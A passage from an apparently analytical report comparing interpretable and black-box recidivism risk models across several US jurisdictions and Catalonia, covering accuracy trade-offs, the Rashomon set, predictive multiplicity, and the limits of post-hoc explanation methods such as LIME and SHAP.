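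Wang and colleagues counted logistic regression as non-interpretable if it used a large number of weights. In Broward, such a regression tied for the highest AUC for any new charge within two years, at 0.670. The more complex methods did no better, with 0.664 for the EBM, 0.658 for the random forest and 0.655 for boosted trees. These differences mean little, though, because AUCs in this small county typically varied by 0.02 or more between test samples. The comparison is clearer in Kentucky's much larger dataset, where boosted trees came first for all 12 outcomes, by small margins.

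In Broward, CART was the weakest of the four interpretable methods for 11 of the 12 outcomes, and over two years it trailed the best black box by 4.7 to 6.7 points. In Kentucky it trailed by only 1.3 to 2.1 points. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference, because a tree divides people into smaller and smaller groups, and Broward had fewer people to divide. But Wang and colleagues also let the Kentucky trees use up to ten questions in a row, compared with at most five in Broward. CART may therefore have kept its accuracy in Kentucky by using trees too large to read.

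RiskSLIM's short point tables were the weakest interpretable models in Kentucky. Over two years they trailed boosted trees by 2.7 to 5.1 points. The three-row table for any new conviction had an AUC of 0.708, almost the same as the 0.711 of the PSA, which Kentucky already used.

Moving a model to another place reduced its accuracy more than making it interpretable did. For general recidivism within two years, the black boxes that Wang and colleagues trained in Kentucky lost 3.5 to 6.0 points when tested in Broward. Black boxes trained in Broward lost 5.1 to 8.6 points when tested in Kentucky, and interpretable models lost 4.6 to 12.0. Some of the loss may come from different labels, since the Kentucky data counted only charges that ended in conviction and the Broward data counted any charge. Still, a county that buys a sophisticated tool from elsewhere could get worse predictions than one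 that fits an interpretable model to its own records.

### Why CART and C5.0 fell short

Zeng and colleagues had found even larger failures of single trees in 2015. They tried nine methods on the 15-state data, including CART and C5.0, another greedy method for building trees. SLIM's point tables could use at most eight facts. These are some of the AUCs for a new arrest within three years:

| Arrest for | Share arrested | CART | C5.0 tree | SLIM | Ridge regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
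|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drug offence | 20% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 3% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

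Ridge regression here is a logistic regression that keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting. The trees did worst on rare outcomes. Zeng and colleagues penalized missed reoffenders more than false alarms, trying 19 weightings, to stop the methods from predicting that nobody would commit a rare crime. Regression and boosted trees mostly adjusted their predictions, but CART and C5.0 almost always still predicted no arrest for anyone, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

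Zeng and colleagues blame the greedy search used to build the trees, and suggest that better optimised trees might not have this problem. SLIM's results partly support this explanation by showing that a readable model can predict rare outcomes. The random forests also failed on the rarest outcomes, so switching to a black box did not guarantee success.

The test may have understated how accurate trees are. Zeng and colleagues calculated the AUC from the yes-or-no predictions of the 19 versions, not by ranking people by the risk in their leaf. If every leaf predicts "no arrest", an AUC calculated this way doesn't reflect how well the tree separates higher risks from lower ones. Ma and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.757 for CART on much the same prisoners, compared with 0.68 in this test. They also used different inputs, so the method of testing may explain only part of the gap.

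Zeng and colleagues also found that, for almost every outcome, neither program produced an acceptable tree with eight leaves or fewer. The exception was CART's tree for arrest for any offence. It did about as well as a SLIM table and a regression of similar size. All three identified 70% to 79% of the people who were arrested again, with false positive rates of 43% to 48%.

### A larger gap in Georgia

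*Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) found a clearer trade-off. The data covered 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, of whom 58% reoffended within three years. The decision tree had an AUC of 0.74. LASSO, a regression that drops the less useful factors, had 0.77, and boosted trees had 0.81. Out of every 1,000 people, the decision tree labelled 690 correctly, LASSO 710 and boosted trees 740.

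The tree therefore made 50 more errors per 1,000 people than the boosted trees, and LASSO made 30 more. An agency would have good reason to care about differences of that size, especially if it made thousands of decisions a year. The tree, with 64 leaves, was also too big to print in the article.

The gap may be larger because the Georgia data had 62 inputs, including jobs, drug tests and gang membership, which gave complex methods more combinations to use. But some of the most important inputs, such as the share of days a person was employed, describe what happened during parole, so a board deciding whether to release someone could not have known them. The comparison is therefore more relevant to supervising people on parole than to granting it. Ingram and colleagues did not try an EBM or an optimised tree, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

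### The cost of using one short tree

A single tree is often not the most accurate interpretable model. The next table shows AUCs for general recidivism. The third column gives the tree's AUC, using the better result where a study tried two ways of building one, and the fourth gives the AUC of the best regression or EBM.

| Data | Short point table | Single tree | Regression or EBM | Best forest or boosted trees |
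|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states (Ma and colleagues) | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.769 |
| Pennsylvania | not tested | 0.707 | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| Broward County | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.670 | 0.658 |
| Kentucky | 0.708 | 0.746 | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Georgia | not tested | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

An agency willing to use any model in the middle three columns would give up about one point in the 15 states, in Pennsylvania and in Kentucky, four in Georgia and nothing in Broward. Using only a single tree would mean giving up 4.5 points in Broward and seven in Georgia. But some of the agencies willing to use any of these models would be choosing a regression with dozens of weights, which is open but which few judges could work through by hand.

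In Kentucky, the EBM lost 0.8 points and the three-row table lost 5.1, so most of the table's loss came from making it very short. An agency that finds its point table too inaccurate could try adding rows before turning to a black box.

### The case for complex models

Richard Berk, a prominent advocate of random forests, and Justin Bleich argued in 2013 that modern machine learning brings substantial gains in accuracy. In the same year, Nikolaj Tollenaar and Peter van der Heijden concluded from Dutch data that it had no real advantage over traditional statistics. Zeng and colleagues point out that this second conclusion assumes well-prepared data. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much an analyst can be expected to know. Someone fitting a regression may need to know beforehand that a drug arrest matters more for young people, whereas a random forest can detect this pattern from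 the data.

Berk has often used forests to predict serious and rare events, such as murders by people on probation or parole. If one missed murder is considered as bad as 20 false alarms, it makes sense to label someone high risk when their chance of committing murder is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Among 21 people with exactly that risk, one would be expected to commit murder, so labelling all of them high risk would be as bad as labelling none. A developer can build this 20 to 1 ratio into a forest, so that it favours questions that identify the few dangerous people over questions that improve the average prediction.

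Any well-calibrated model can use a cut-off of 5%, and SLIM can take the ratio into account when it assigns the points, so a forest is not necessary for this. But the results for fatal violence, where SLIM had an AUC of 0.62 and boosted trees had 0.70, support Berk's concern about simple models. A difference of 0.08 is a lot to give up if an agency mainly wants to prevent murders. Ridge regression came much closer, with 0.68, and the random forest did no better than chance, though Berk might have tuned it differently.

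Durham's HART applied the same idea in a police station. According to Oswald and colleagues, its builders designed it to overestimate a suspect's risk more readily than underestimate it. When researchers tested it on new custody events, it still missed nearly half of the people who had a high-risk outcome. Its overall accuracy cannot be compared with that of the American models, because HART sorted people into three risk levels rather than two. The test showed that a random forest could work on new cases from the same force, but it did not show that a ten-row point table would have done worse.

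*Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour* (Suh, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) makes a more direct comparison, using data on 679 people aged 11 to 17 from a trial of family therapy in England. The models predicted whether each person would have a police record of offending in the next 18 months, as 43% did. Of the two black-box models, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.85 and a random forest had 0.82. Two kinds of regression also had 0.82.

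At the cut-off that Suh and colleagues used, boosted trees caught 90% of those who offended and logistic regression caught 85%. Among 1,000 similar young people, boosted trees would find about 21 more of the 430 who offend, but also raise nine more false alarms. For a service that offers help, the extra cases found seem worth the extra false alarms. Predicting that everyone with a recent offence, and nobody else, would offend already gave an AUC of 0.81. In these data nobody without a recent offence went on to offend, which is unlikely to hold everywhere.

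Supporters of complex models can also cite reported reductions in crime. Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, write that a forecasting tool for Pennsylvania's parole board reduced both violent and non-violent crime. Ingram and colleagues are more cautious about Berk's 2017 evaluation of that state's forecasts, saying that it found no evidence of harm to public safety and reached no definite conclusions. Neither account compares the tool with a simpler one.

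### Simple rules that did as well

In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published the best-known opposing result. They showed that COMPAS, with up to 137 inputs, was no more accurate than a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions. Suh and colleagues still cite the finding as a challenge for the field. It is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but a weaker one against machine learning, because COMPAS may itself be a fairly simple formula, and in Wang and colleagues' Broward data its AUC of 0.631 was lower than those of the EBM, the random forest and boosted trees.

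Earlier studies give only modest support to complex machine learning methods. Verrey and colleagues, who propose a machine learning tool for British police records, write that such tools can vastly exceed traditional risk assessments. They also counted which methods were best in 11 earlier studies. Regression was best in five of the seven studies that tried it, random forests in three of seven, boosting in one of three and single decision trees in none of three. The count does not contradict their claim, because they include regression in machine learning, but it gives an agency little reason to prefer a random forest to a regression.

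Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, tested whether rules that people can apply in their heads could compete with complex models. They made each rule in three steps:

1. Select a few useful factors, adding one at a time.
2. Fit a regression to those factors.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 3 or −3, and round them to whole numbers.

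For example, weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3 become 3, 2 and 1. On 21 public datasets, this quick method and SLIM's much slower search both averaged 86% accuracy.

Jung and colleagues also used records from a large American city to make a bail rule. It predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, the only risk that judges there could legally consider. Defendants get 3 points if they are aged 18 to 20, 2 points from 21 to 30, 1 point from 31 to 50 and none after that. One earlier missed date adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. The rule releases anyone with 3 points or fewer without bail, so a 40-year-old who has missed one court date is released, while a 25-year-old with the same record has to post bail.

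By their estimate, this two-factor rule would release 79% of defendants without bail, compared with the 69% whom judges released, and slightly fewer would miss court. A random forest with 64 factors did almost exactly as well. But people may miss court for different reasons than they reoffend, so the rule could be worse at predicting new crimes.

The other 21 datasets cover subjects such as mushrooms, wine and credit applications. On these, simple rules with five factors had an average AUC of 0.87, about as good as full regressions but clearly below the 0.92 of random forests.

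Many published results for black boxes are doubtful. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of black-box models and judged 31 to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the researchers had analysed the data. A common fault was too few violent people for the number of inputs. The guideline the reviewers followed recommends more than 20 violent cases per input, but half of the 40 models had fewer than ten. One Austrian study had 46 cases and 37 inputs. With so few cases per input, a model can easily overfit, as COVR did.

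The AUCs in the review ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but Kozhevnikova and colleagues do not recommend any of the models for use. They advise researchers to keep black-box models for large, complex data and to use simpler methods for routine records. However, they left interpretable models out of the review, so it cannot show that those are better. The rating is strict, because a study usually counts as high risk if nobody has tested its model on an outside sample, even if the analysis was otherwise sound.

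### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these comparisons lack outcomes for defendants who were not released. In the data Jung and colleagues studied, 31% of defendants had to post bail, and 55% of those stayed in jail until trial. So nobody knows whether about 170 of every 1,000 defendants would have come to court if released.

The defendants missing from the data differ systematically from those in it. Suppose 100 young defendants have the same record on paper. The judge releases 40 who come to the hearing with an employer or a parent, and eight of them miss court. The other 60 stay in jail, but 30 of them would have missed court if released. The true rate for the group is 38%, but a model trained on the released defendants will estimate 20%. A point table and a random forest would both make this mistake. Researchers who then test the two models on released defendants will not notice it, and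 the model that scores better may not be the better one for the people in jail.

Jung and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes with another model. They checked the estimates by comparing judges, some of whom released over 90% of defendants and others only half. Some judges agreed with the two-factor rule in nearly 80% of their cases, so most outcomes were known for them. The estimated share of missed court dates was 12% to 14% for these judges, about the same as for the others. This similarity makes a large error in the estimates less likely, but few of the other comparisons include such a check. The Georgia data, for example, contain only people who got parole.

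### Tests on the same population

Even in careful comparisons, models are usually tested on people from the same place and period as the training data. Only three of the 38 studies in the review by Kozhevnikova and colleagues used an outside sample. Suh and colleagues split their data in 100 different ways, but all of it came from the same 679 young people, so the three-point lead of boosted trees might not hold in another group.

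Models' accuracy and their ranking can both change in a new setting. Wang and colleagues trained boosted trees on Kentucky data to predict violent charges within six months, and the AUC was 0.85 in Kentucky but 0.63 in Broward. For drug charges within six months, boosted trees led the EBM by about two points in Kentucky, but the EBM led by 2.5 when the Kentucky models were tested in Broward. An agency choosing between two models therefore learns more from testing them on its own recent cases than from a small difference in a published table.

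### Unequal errors behind one average

Two models with the same AUC can make different mistakes at the cut-off an agency uses. Zeng and colleagues note that a model for sentencing needs few false positives, while one for screening needs to catch as many high-risk people as possible. The AUC alone does not show which model is better for either purpose.

Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. The counts that Ma and colleagues published for EADTC imply that it labelled 71% of Black prisoners and 69% of White prisoners correctly. But among people with no new arrest, it labelled 44% of Black prisoners high risk, compared with 36% of White prisoners. Among people with a new arrest, it labelled 22% of Black prisoners and 26% of White prisoners low risk. Ma and colleagues report a wider gap in false positive rates, 49% for Black prisoners and 36% for White prisoners, but their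 counts do not support the 49% figure.

In Georgia, the most accurate model, boosted trees, also had the largest racial gap in false positives. Its false positive rate was 30% higher for Black people than for White people, according to Ingram and colleagues. The rate was 26% higher with the decision tree and 20% higher with LASSO and the random forest. A parole board that switched from LASSO to boosted trees would label 30 more people in 1,000 correctly, but would have to decide whether that justified a wider racial gap in false positives.

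## Why many different models are almost equally accurate

In most of the American comparisons, methods as different as regression and random forests came within a point or two of each other. A likely explanation is that the records hold limited information about who will reoffend, and a fairly simple model can use most of it. Rudin argues more generally that where outcomes are hard to predict, many models are about equally accurate, so at least one of them is probably interpretable. But equally accurate models can also give the same person different predictions, which makes the reasons for any one model's prediction look arbitrary.

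### Why accuracy levels off

Suppose 100 men leave prison with the same entry for every fact a tool records, and 40 of them reoffend. Any model, however complex, has to give all 100 the same prediction, so it can be right about 60 of them at most. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), which concerns predictions about children's later lives, describes three reasons why people who look identical in the data have different outcomes. Some causes arise only after the prediction, such as one man losing his job in the third month. Others exist at the time but nobody records them, such as a sister's offer of a room. The records may also be too coarse, such as a form with one "drug problem" box for both weekend cannabis smokers and daily heroin users.

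A developer can tell the 100 men apart by adding inputs, but many additions will not help. If eight of the men were born in May and, by chance, six of them reoffended, a deep enough tree will learn to predict reoffending for men born in May. Of the next eight such men, about three will reoffend, so the rule will misclassify about five. Without the rule, the tree would misclassify about three.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, randomly flipped some of the labels in four real datasets, as if a clerk had recorded the wrong outcome, and used cross-validation to choose the depth of a CART tree. The more labels they flipped, the shallower the best tree became. Random errors make a model's measured accuracy vary more from sample to sample, so a complicated model is more likely to look good by luck. For example, a tree that mislabels 20% of people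 will appear to mislabel 26% if a tenth of the labels are flipped (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). In samples of 200 people, the measured error rate then typically varies by 3.1 percentage points, up from 2.8 without the flips. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that developers facing such errors have to simplify their models even if the real causes of the outcome are complex.

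This reasoning applies only to random errors. Differences in arrest rates between neighbourhoods are not random, so a complex model might be more accurate than a point table on arrest data only because it predicts police behaviour better.

Nobody knows how close current tools are to the limit. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information a researcher has, and that better data may make it predictable later. The best Georgia model had a higher AUC than any model in the other four American datasets, perhaps because it could use data on drug tests and employment during parole.

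### The Rashomon set

Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the "Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. Let F be a family of models, such as all decision trees with up to four questions in a row. Let L(f) be the share of the records that a model f mislabels, and let f* be the model in F that mislabels the fewest. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

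R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best tree mislabels 30% of people and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree in the family that mislabels 31% or fewer.

Rudin takes a broad family that includes both complex and simple models. Her argument has three steps:

1. A limited amount of data cannot single out one best model, so many models with different predictions come close to the best.
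2. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simpler model can closely imitate.
3. The simpler model is then almost as accurate, so it belongs to the set too.

An accurate interpretable model therefore probably exists, although finding it may take a lot of computation. Rudin presents this argument as a reason to expect such a model but doesn't claim it proves that every dataset has one.

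Experiments by Semenova and colleagues support the first step. They listed all the good trees of limited depth for 12 datasets and found that the number generally rose as they flipped more labels. The COMPAS data, which were already noisy, had more good trees than cleaner datasets. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments like these and not on a complete theory.

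### What the argument assumes

The second step is the weakest, because a large set of accurate models may not contain a simple one. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) first consider the case where the simple models are a random draw from the complex family. If 1% of the family is accurate, about 460 random models have a 99% chance of including an accurate one (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰).

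The share of good models in real datasets is far smaller. For trees with seven questions in a row, even the datasets with the largest shares had only about one good tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰, because most possible trees are nonsense. If the 475 billion small trees possible for the 15-state data were drawn at random from a family with so few good trees, almost certainly none of them would be good. The argument therefore depends on where the simple models lie as well as on how many good models there are.

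Semenova, Rudin and Parr give two conditions under which some simple model will be almost as accurate as a good complex one. A small change to a model must change its measured error only slightly, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. They admit that developers usually cannot check these conditions.

The second condition fails in the invented data on supervision after release, where two facts matter only in combination. A tree that splits on both facts mislabels 20% of people. Every point table without a row for the combination mislabels at least 30%, so these tables are not close to the good models in accuracy.

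The conclusion also depends on the tolerance, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr set at five percentage points in their experiments. A model could therefore make 50 more errors per 1,000 people than the best one and still count as good. The decision tree in Georgia made about that many more errors than boosted trees, and few agencies would call the two equally accurate. In some of the theorems, "simple" means only that the model comes from a smaller family, which does not guarantee that a judge could read it.

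*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a practical test, which is to run several standard methods and see whether they perform alike. In the 38 public datasets that Semenova, Rudin and Parr examined, five methods gave similar results wherever the share of good trees was large, and sometimes where it was small. Two of the five were logistic regression and CART, so a developer who gets similar results from all five already has a fairly simple model. The test is more useful for deciding whether to spend hours of computing time looking for a short point table. The results would have supported such a search in Kentucky, but would have given less reason to expect success in Georgia.

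### When equally good models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about the same man, so that one labels him high risk and the other low risk. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. The man can fairly ask why the agency used the model that labeled him high risk. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this problem a "crisis of justifiability," a phrase from Emily Black and colleagues.

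*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of how much almost equally accurate models disagree in their predictions. Both compare the most accurate model with every alternative whose accuracy is within a set tolerance of it. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one alternative. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the agency switched to a single alternative.

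Their invented example has 100 people in four groups of 25, and four formulas that each get a different group wrong, so each formula is 75% accurate. Any two formulas give different labels to 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. Every person gets one label from three of the formulas and the other from the fourth, so the ambiguity is 100%.

When the best model is less accurate, models that perform nearly as well have more room to disagree with it. Marx and colleagues prove a limit on the discrepancy, which is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching from the best model to one of these others. The limit is twice the best model's error rate, plus the tolerance. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, the best model of the kind they studied, which adds up weights, had an error rate of 32.7%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is about 66%. The actual discrepancy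 was 17%. The ambiguity was 44%, meaning that the choice among nearly equal models could change the prediction for 44% of people. Across eight recidivism and bail datasets, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It can also differ between groups. For violent rearrest in the COMPAS data, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for White people.

Other kinds of model also disagree on these data. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) reports an ambiguity of 29% and a discrepancy of 11% for rule lists, again with a one-point tolerance. Random forests, which are black boxes, have the same problem. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) introduced a measure called self-consistency, the probability that two models trained by the same method on different samples give a person the same label. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that, with random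 forests, this probability was only about 0.5 for about 20% of people in the COMPAS data, as it would be if coin tosses decided their labels.

Models that make the same predictions for almost everybody can still weight the same factors differently. Marx and colleagues compared two formulas for the COMPAS data that had the same error rate and almost identical predictions. In one, being 25 or younger had a weight of 0.5, and having five or more prior offences had a weight of 16.6. In the other, the weights were 10.3 and 10.1. A young man with a long record could therefore be told that his age hardly mattered or that it mattered about as much as his record, depending on which formula was used.

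Breiman originally used the Rashomon effect to warn against treating one model's explanation as the truth about the world. This warning applies to point tables as much as to black boxes. A parole board can use a published table to correct a prisoner's score, but it can't learn from the table what makes the prisoner dangerous.

### The RisCanvi study

In June 2026 Singh and Castillo published a study of this problem in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi's regression with boosted trees. Singh and Castillo tested both models against point tables that they built with SLIM. They allowed no negative points, so a prisoner's progress on a factor could never raise their score.

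The models were trained on data about people released from 2010 to 2018 and tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended within five years. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on reoffenders and its accuracy on non-reoffenders.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
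| SLIM point table | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Boosted trees | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |

RisCanvi has the highest accuracy in the table only because it labels most people low risk. Labelling everyone low risk would have been about as accurate. The point table came within 0.7 percentage points of boosted trees in balanced accuracy, so the study gives Catalonia little reason to choose a black-box model.

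The gap between RisCanvi and the new models is harder to interpret. Singh and Castillo built the point tables to maximise balanced accuracy and compared all the models by their labels, not by how well they ranked people. A lower cut-off for RisCanvi would have caught more reoffenders but raised more false alarms, and might have closed part of the gap.

To study disagreement, they ran ten searches for point tables whose error was within one percentage point of the best they had found. They kept the 78 tables with the most similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Two of these tables picked at random give a randomly chosen person the same label 91% of the time. Nearly 70% of people got the same label from all 78.

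The remaining 30% or so of people were mostly close to the cut-off between the two labels. Two tables picked at random agreed on these people about 70% of the time, as they would if 64 tables gave a person one label and 14 gave the other.

Singh and Castillo also calculated how much the tables could have disagreed. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is therefore greatest when errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. With 78 tables that each mislabel 35% of people, 27 or 28 would then be wrong about each person, and two tables picked at random would agree on only 54% of people. The observed agreement was much higher because the tables tended to be wrong about the same people. Yet the points for a given factor varied widely from table to table, so even prisoners who got the same label from every table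 could have received different reasons for it.

### Comparing Catalonia with the COMPAS data

Singh and Castillo conclude that disagreement is limited in Catalonia, whereas earlier work found a lot of it in the COMPAS data. They suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced disagreement, because their tables could not have negative points and had to treat groups similarly, while the earlier models only had to be accurate. The effect of fairness requirements is uncertain, though, since *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which such requirements made predictions for individuals more arbitrary.

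The two results also measure different things. The 91% is an average over pairs of models, while the 44% in the COMPAS data is the share of people whose label at least one rival model could change. The closest Catalan figure to the 44% is the 30% of people who got mixed labels. That 30% comes from only 78 tables, and a complete search could raise it but not lower it.

A partial search can miss much of the ambiguity in a dataset. When Marx and colleagues used 1,100 ordinary regressions instead of searching all the formulas, the ambiguity in the COMPAS data appeared to be 10% instead of 44%. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they did not check whether some acceptable table could change each person's label. The true difference between Catalonia and Broward County may therefore be small.

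### Giving each prisoner the lowest risk

An agency could make no prediction wherever good models conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that the share of people without a prediction would then equal the ambiguity. For the COMPAS data that would be 44%, compared with the 27% of patients whom the MacArthur clinical tree left unclassified. Combining the models would give everyone a prediction but make the result harder to read. An agency could also choose a model at random, but people tend to dislike that.

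Singh and Castillo propose scoring each prisoner with every table in the pool and using the lowest risk. They cite the legal principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in favour of the accused. Prisoners usually cannot see the scoring rule, so they cannot object that an equally valid rule would have rated them lower. Under this policy, they would get the lower rating without having to object. Each score still comes from a single table that staff can read.

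On the 2019 releases, the policy lowered the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% and raised the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, at 70.6%. Among 1,000 people like those in the test, the policy would wrongly label about 108 fewer people as high risk and about 41 more reoffenders as low risk. This is worthwhile if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm (108/41). An agency that used Berk's ratio of 20 to 1 would reject the policy. The policy would still miss fewer of the 290 reoffenders among those 1,000 people than RisCanvi does, about 90 compared with about 244.

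Part of the benefit of taking the lowest score may come from the training data. People released between 2015 and 2018 could not count as non-reoffenders by 2019, because five years had not passed, so the training data for those years contain only reoffenders. Reoffenders made up 55% of the training records but 29% of the test group. The point tables' false positive rate rose from 26.1% in training to 43.0% in the test, and taking the lowest score corrects some of this excess. Singh and Castillo accept this explanation but reply that any agency training a model on recent releases would have the same gap in its records. They compared taking the lowest score with combining the tables, choosing one at random and using the highest risk, but not with raising the cut-off of a single table. Raising the cut-off would also reduce false positives and would be easier to explain, but it would miss more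 reoffenders.

The policy also depends on who chooses the tables in the pool. Adding a table can lower a prisoner's risk score but never raise it, so a bigger pool makes the policy more lenient. Two prisoners with similar histories may get scores from different tables, and the only explanation either would receive is that his table gave him the lowest score. If the agency later retrains the models, a prisoner's progress on some factor may stop counting because the new table gives it fewer points. Singh and Castillo limit the proposal to punitive decisions such as refusing parole. If a treatment programme reserves places for high-risk prisoners, using the lowest score could deny someone help.

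Singh and Castillo caution that their results may not hold elsewhere because they studied only one tool, one region and one kind of model. They also did not test whether prison staff would understand the new scores or make better decisions with them.

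## How black-box predictions are explained afterwards and where this fails

An agency with a black-box model may want to keep it and add post-hoc explanations, so that an officer receives a short list of reasons with each score. Developers mostly use four methods. They train a small decision tree to imitate the black box, fit a simple formula to its predictions for cases similar to one person's, assign each factor a share of the score, or look for a change in the person's record that would alter the result. These methods can help developers find faults in a model, but they are much less reliable as a source of reasons to give a prisoner or a judge, because an explanation can sound convincing and still differ from what the model computed.

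### Copying the black box with a tree

A surrogate is a simple model that a developer trains to imitate a complicated one. To build a surrogate tree for a random forest like HART, the developer would run the records of several thousand suspects through the forest and note each suspect's predicted risk level. A program such as CART would then grow a short tree from the same records, using the forest's risk levels in place of what the suspects actually did. The tree therefore approximates the forest's predictions, whether or not they are right.

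The developer then tests the surrogate tree on new people and measures its fidelity, the share of them for whom the tree and the forest give the same label. An officer can read the tree's path to a label aloud, but the forest may have reached that label by a different route.

### Fitting a line around one person

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, imitates the black box only for people who resemble one particular person. It works in three steps:

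1. Make many altered copies of the person's record, for instance with one more arrest or an age two years lower.
2. Run each copy through the black box.
3. Fit a formula that adds up weighted factors to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily.

The weights in the formula serve as the explanation, for example "4 percentage points more risk for each prior arrest". *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) used 1,000 altered copies for each prediction it explained.

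The weights depend on how different the copies are from the original. Suppose the black box behaves like the small tree described earlier, which gives a man under 30 a 79% risk if he has five or more prior arrests and a 23% risk if he has fewer, and LIME is used to explain its prediction for a 27-year-old with five prior arrests. If the copies have four, five and six arrests and count equally, the best-fitting line rises by 28 points per arrest. If there is one copy for each number of arrests from one to nine, the line rises by about 9 points per arrest. Neither line describes the model well, because the model adds 56 points at the fifth arrest and nothing at any other.

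### Dividing the credit for a score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes the difference between one person's prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the factors. It does this with a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when only the factors in the set S are known. With d factors in all, the share of factor i is

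φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of factors in S and the sum runs over every set S of the other factors. This amounts to revealing the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the prediction at the moment when factor i appears.

Suppose that a man's predicted risk is 40% with neither his age nor his prior arrests known, 50% with his age, 60% with his prior arrests and 80% with both. There are two possible orders:

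| Order | Age adds | Prior arrests add |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 points (40 to 50) | 30 points (50 to 80) |
| Prior arrests first | 20 points (60 to 80) | 20 points (40 to 60) |
| Average | 15 points | 25 points |

Age therefore gets 15 points and prior arrests get 25. SHAP's shares always add up to the difference between the starting value and the person's own risk, which for this man is 40 points.

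The calculation grows quickly with more factors. A model with 34 inputs, as many as HART had, would need about 8.6 billion (2³³) sets for each factor. Shortcuts exist for trees, but the general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the shares from a sample of these sets. They also need a way to treat a fact as unknown, because most models cannot run with a blank entry. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution of filling the gap with values from other people's records and averaging the predictions. To hide a man's age, for example, the software might give him the ages of 100 other prisoners in turn.

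### Finding a change that alters the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's record that would have led to a different label, such as "with two fewer arrests the result would be low risk". In principle, the software looks for the smallest such change. In practice, it usually searches near the person's record until it finds another record with a different label, which may not be the nearest one (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*).

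One person can also have several correct counterfactuals. In the small tree, the prediction for the 27-year-old with five prior arrests would change from arrest to no arrest if he either had one fewer prior arrest or were three years older. The counterfactual he is given depends on how the software weighs an arrest against a year of age, which a developer has to decide in advance.

### Reasons for a prediction the model did not make

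Suppose that a surrogate tree makes the same prediction as the black box for 900 of 1,000 people. The other 100 would get explanations for predictions that the black box did not make. A prisoner whom the black box rated high risk might receive reasons for a low-risk rating. The mismatches may also be concentrated among people rated high risk, who have the strongest interest in an explanation. If the black box rated 200 people high risk and all 100 mismatches were among them, half of that group would get a wrong explanation.

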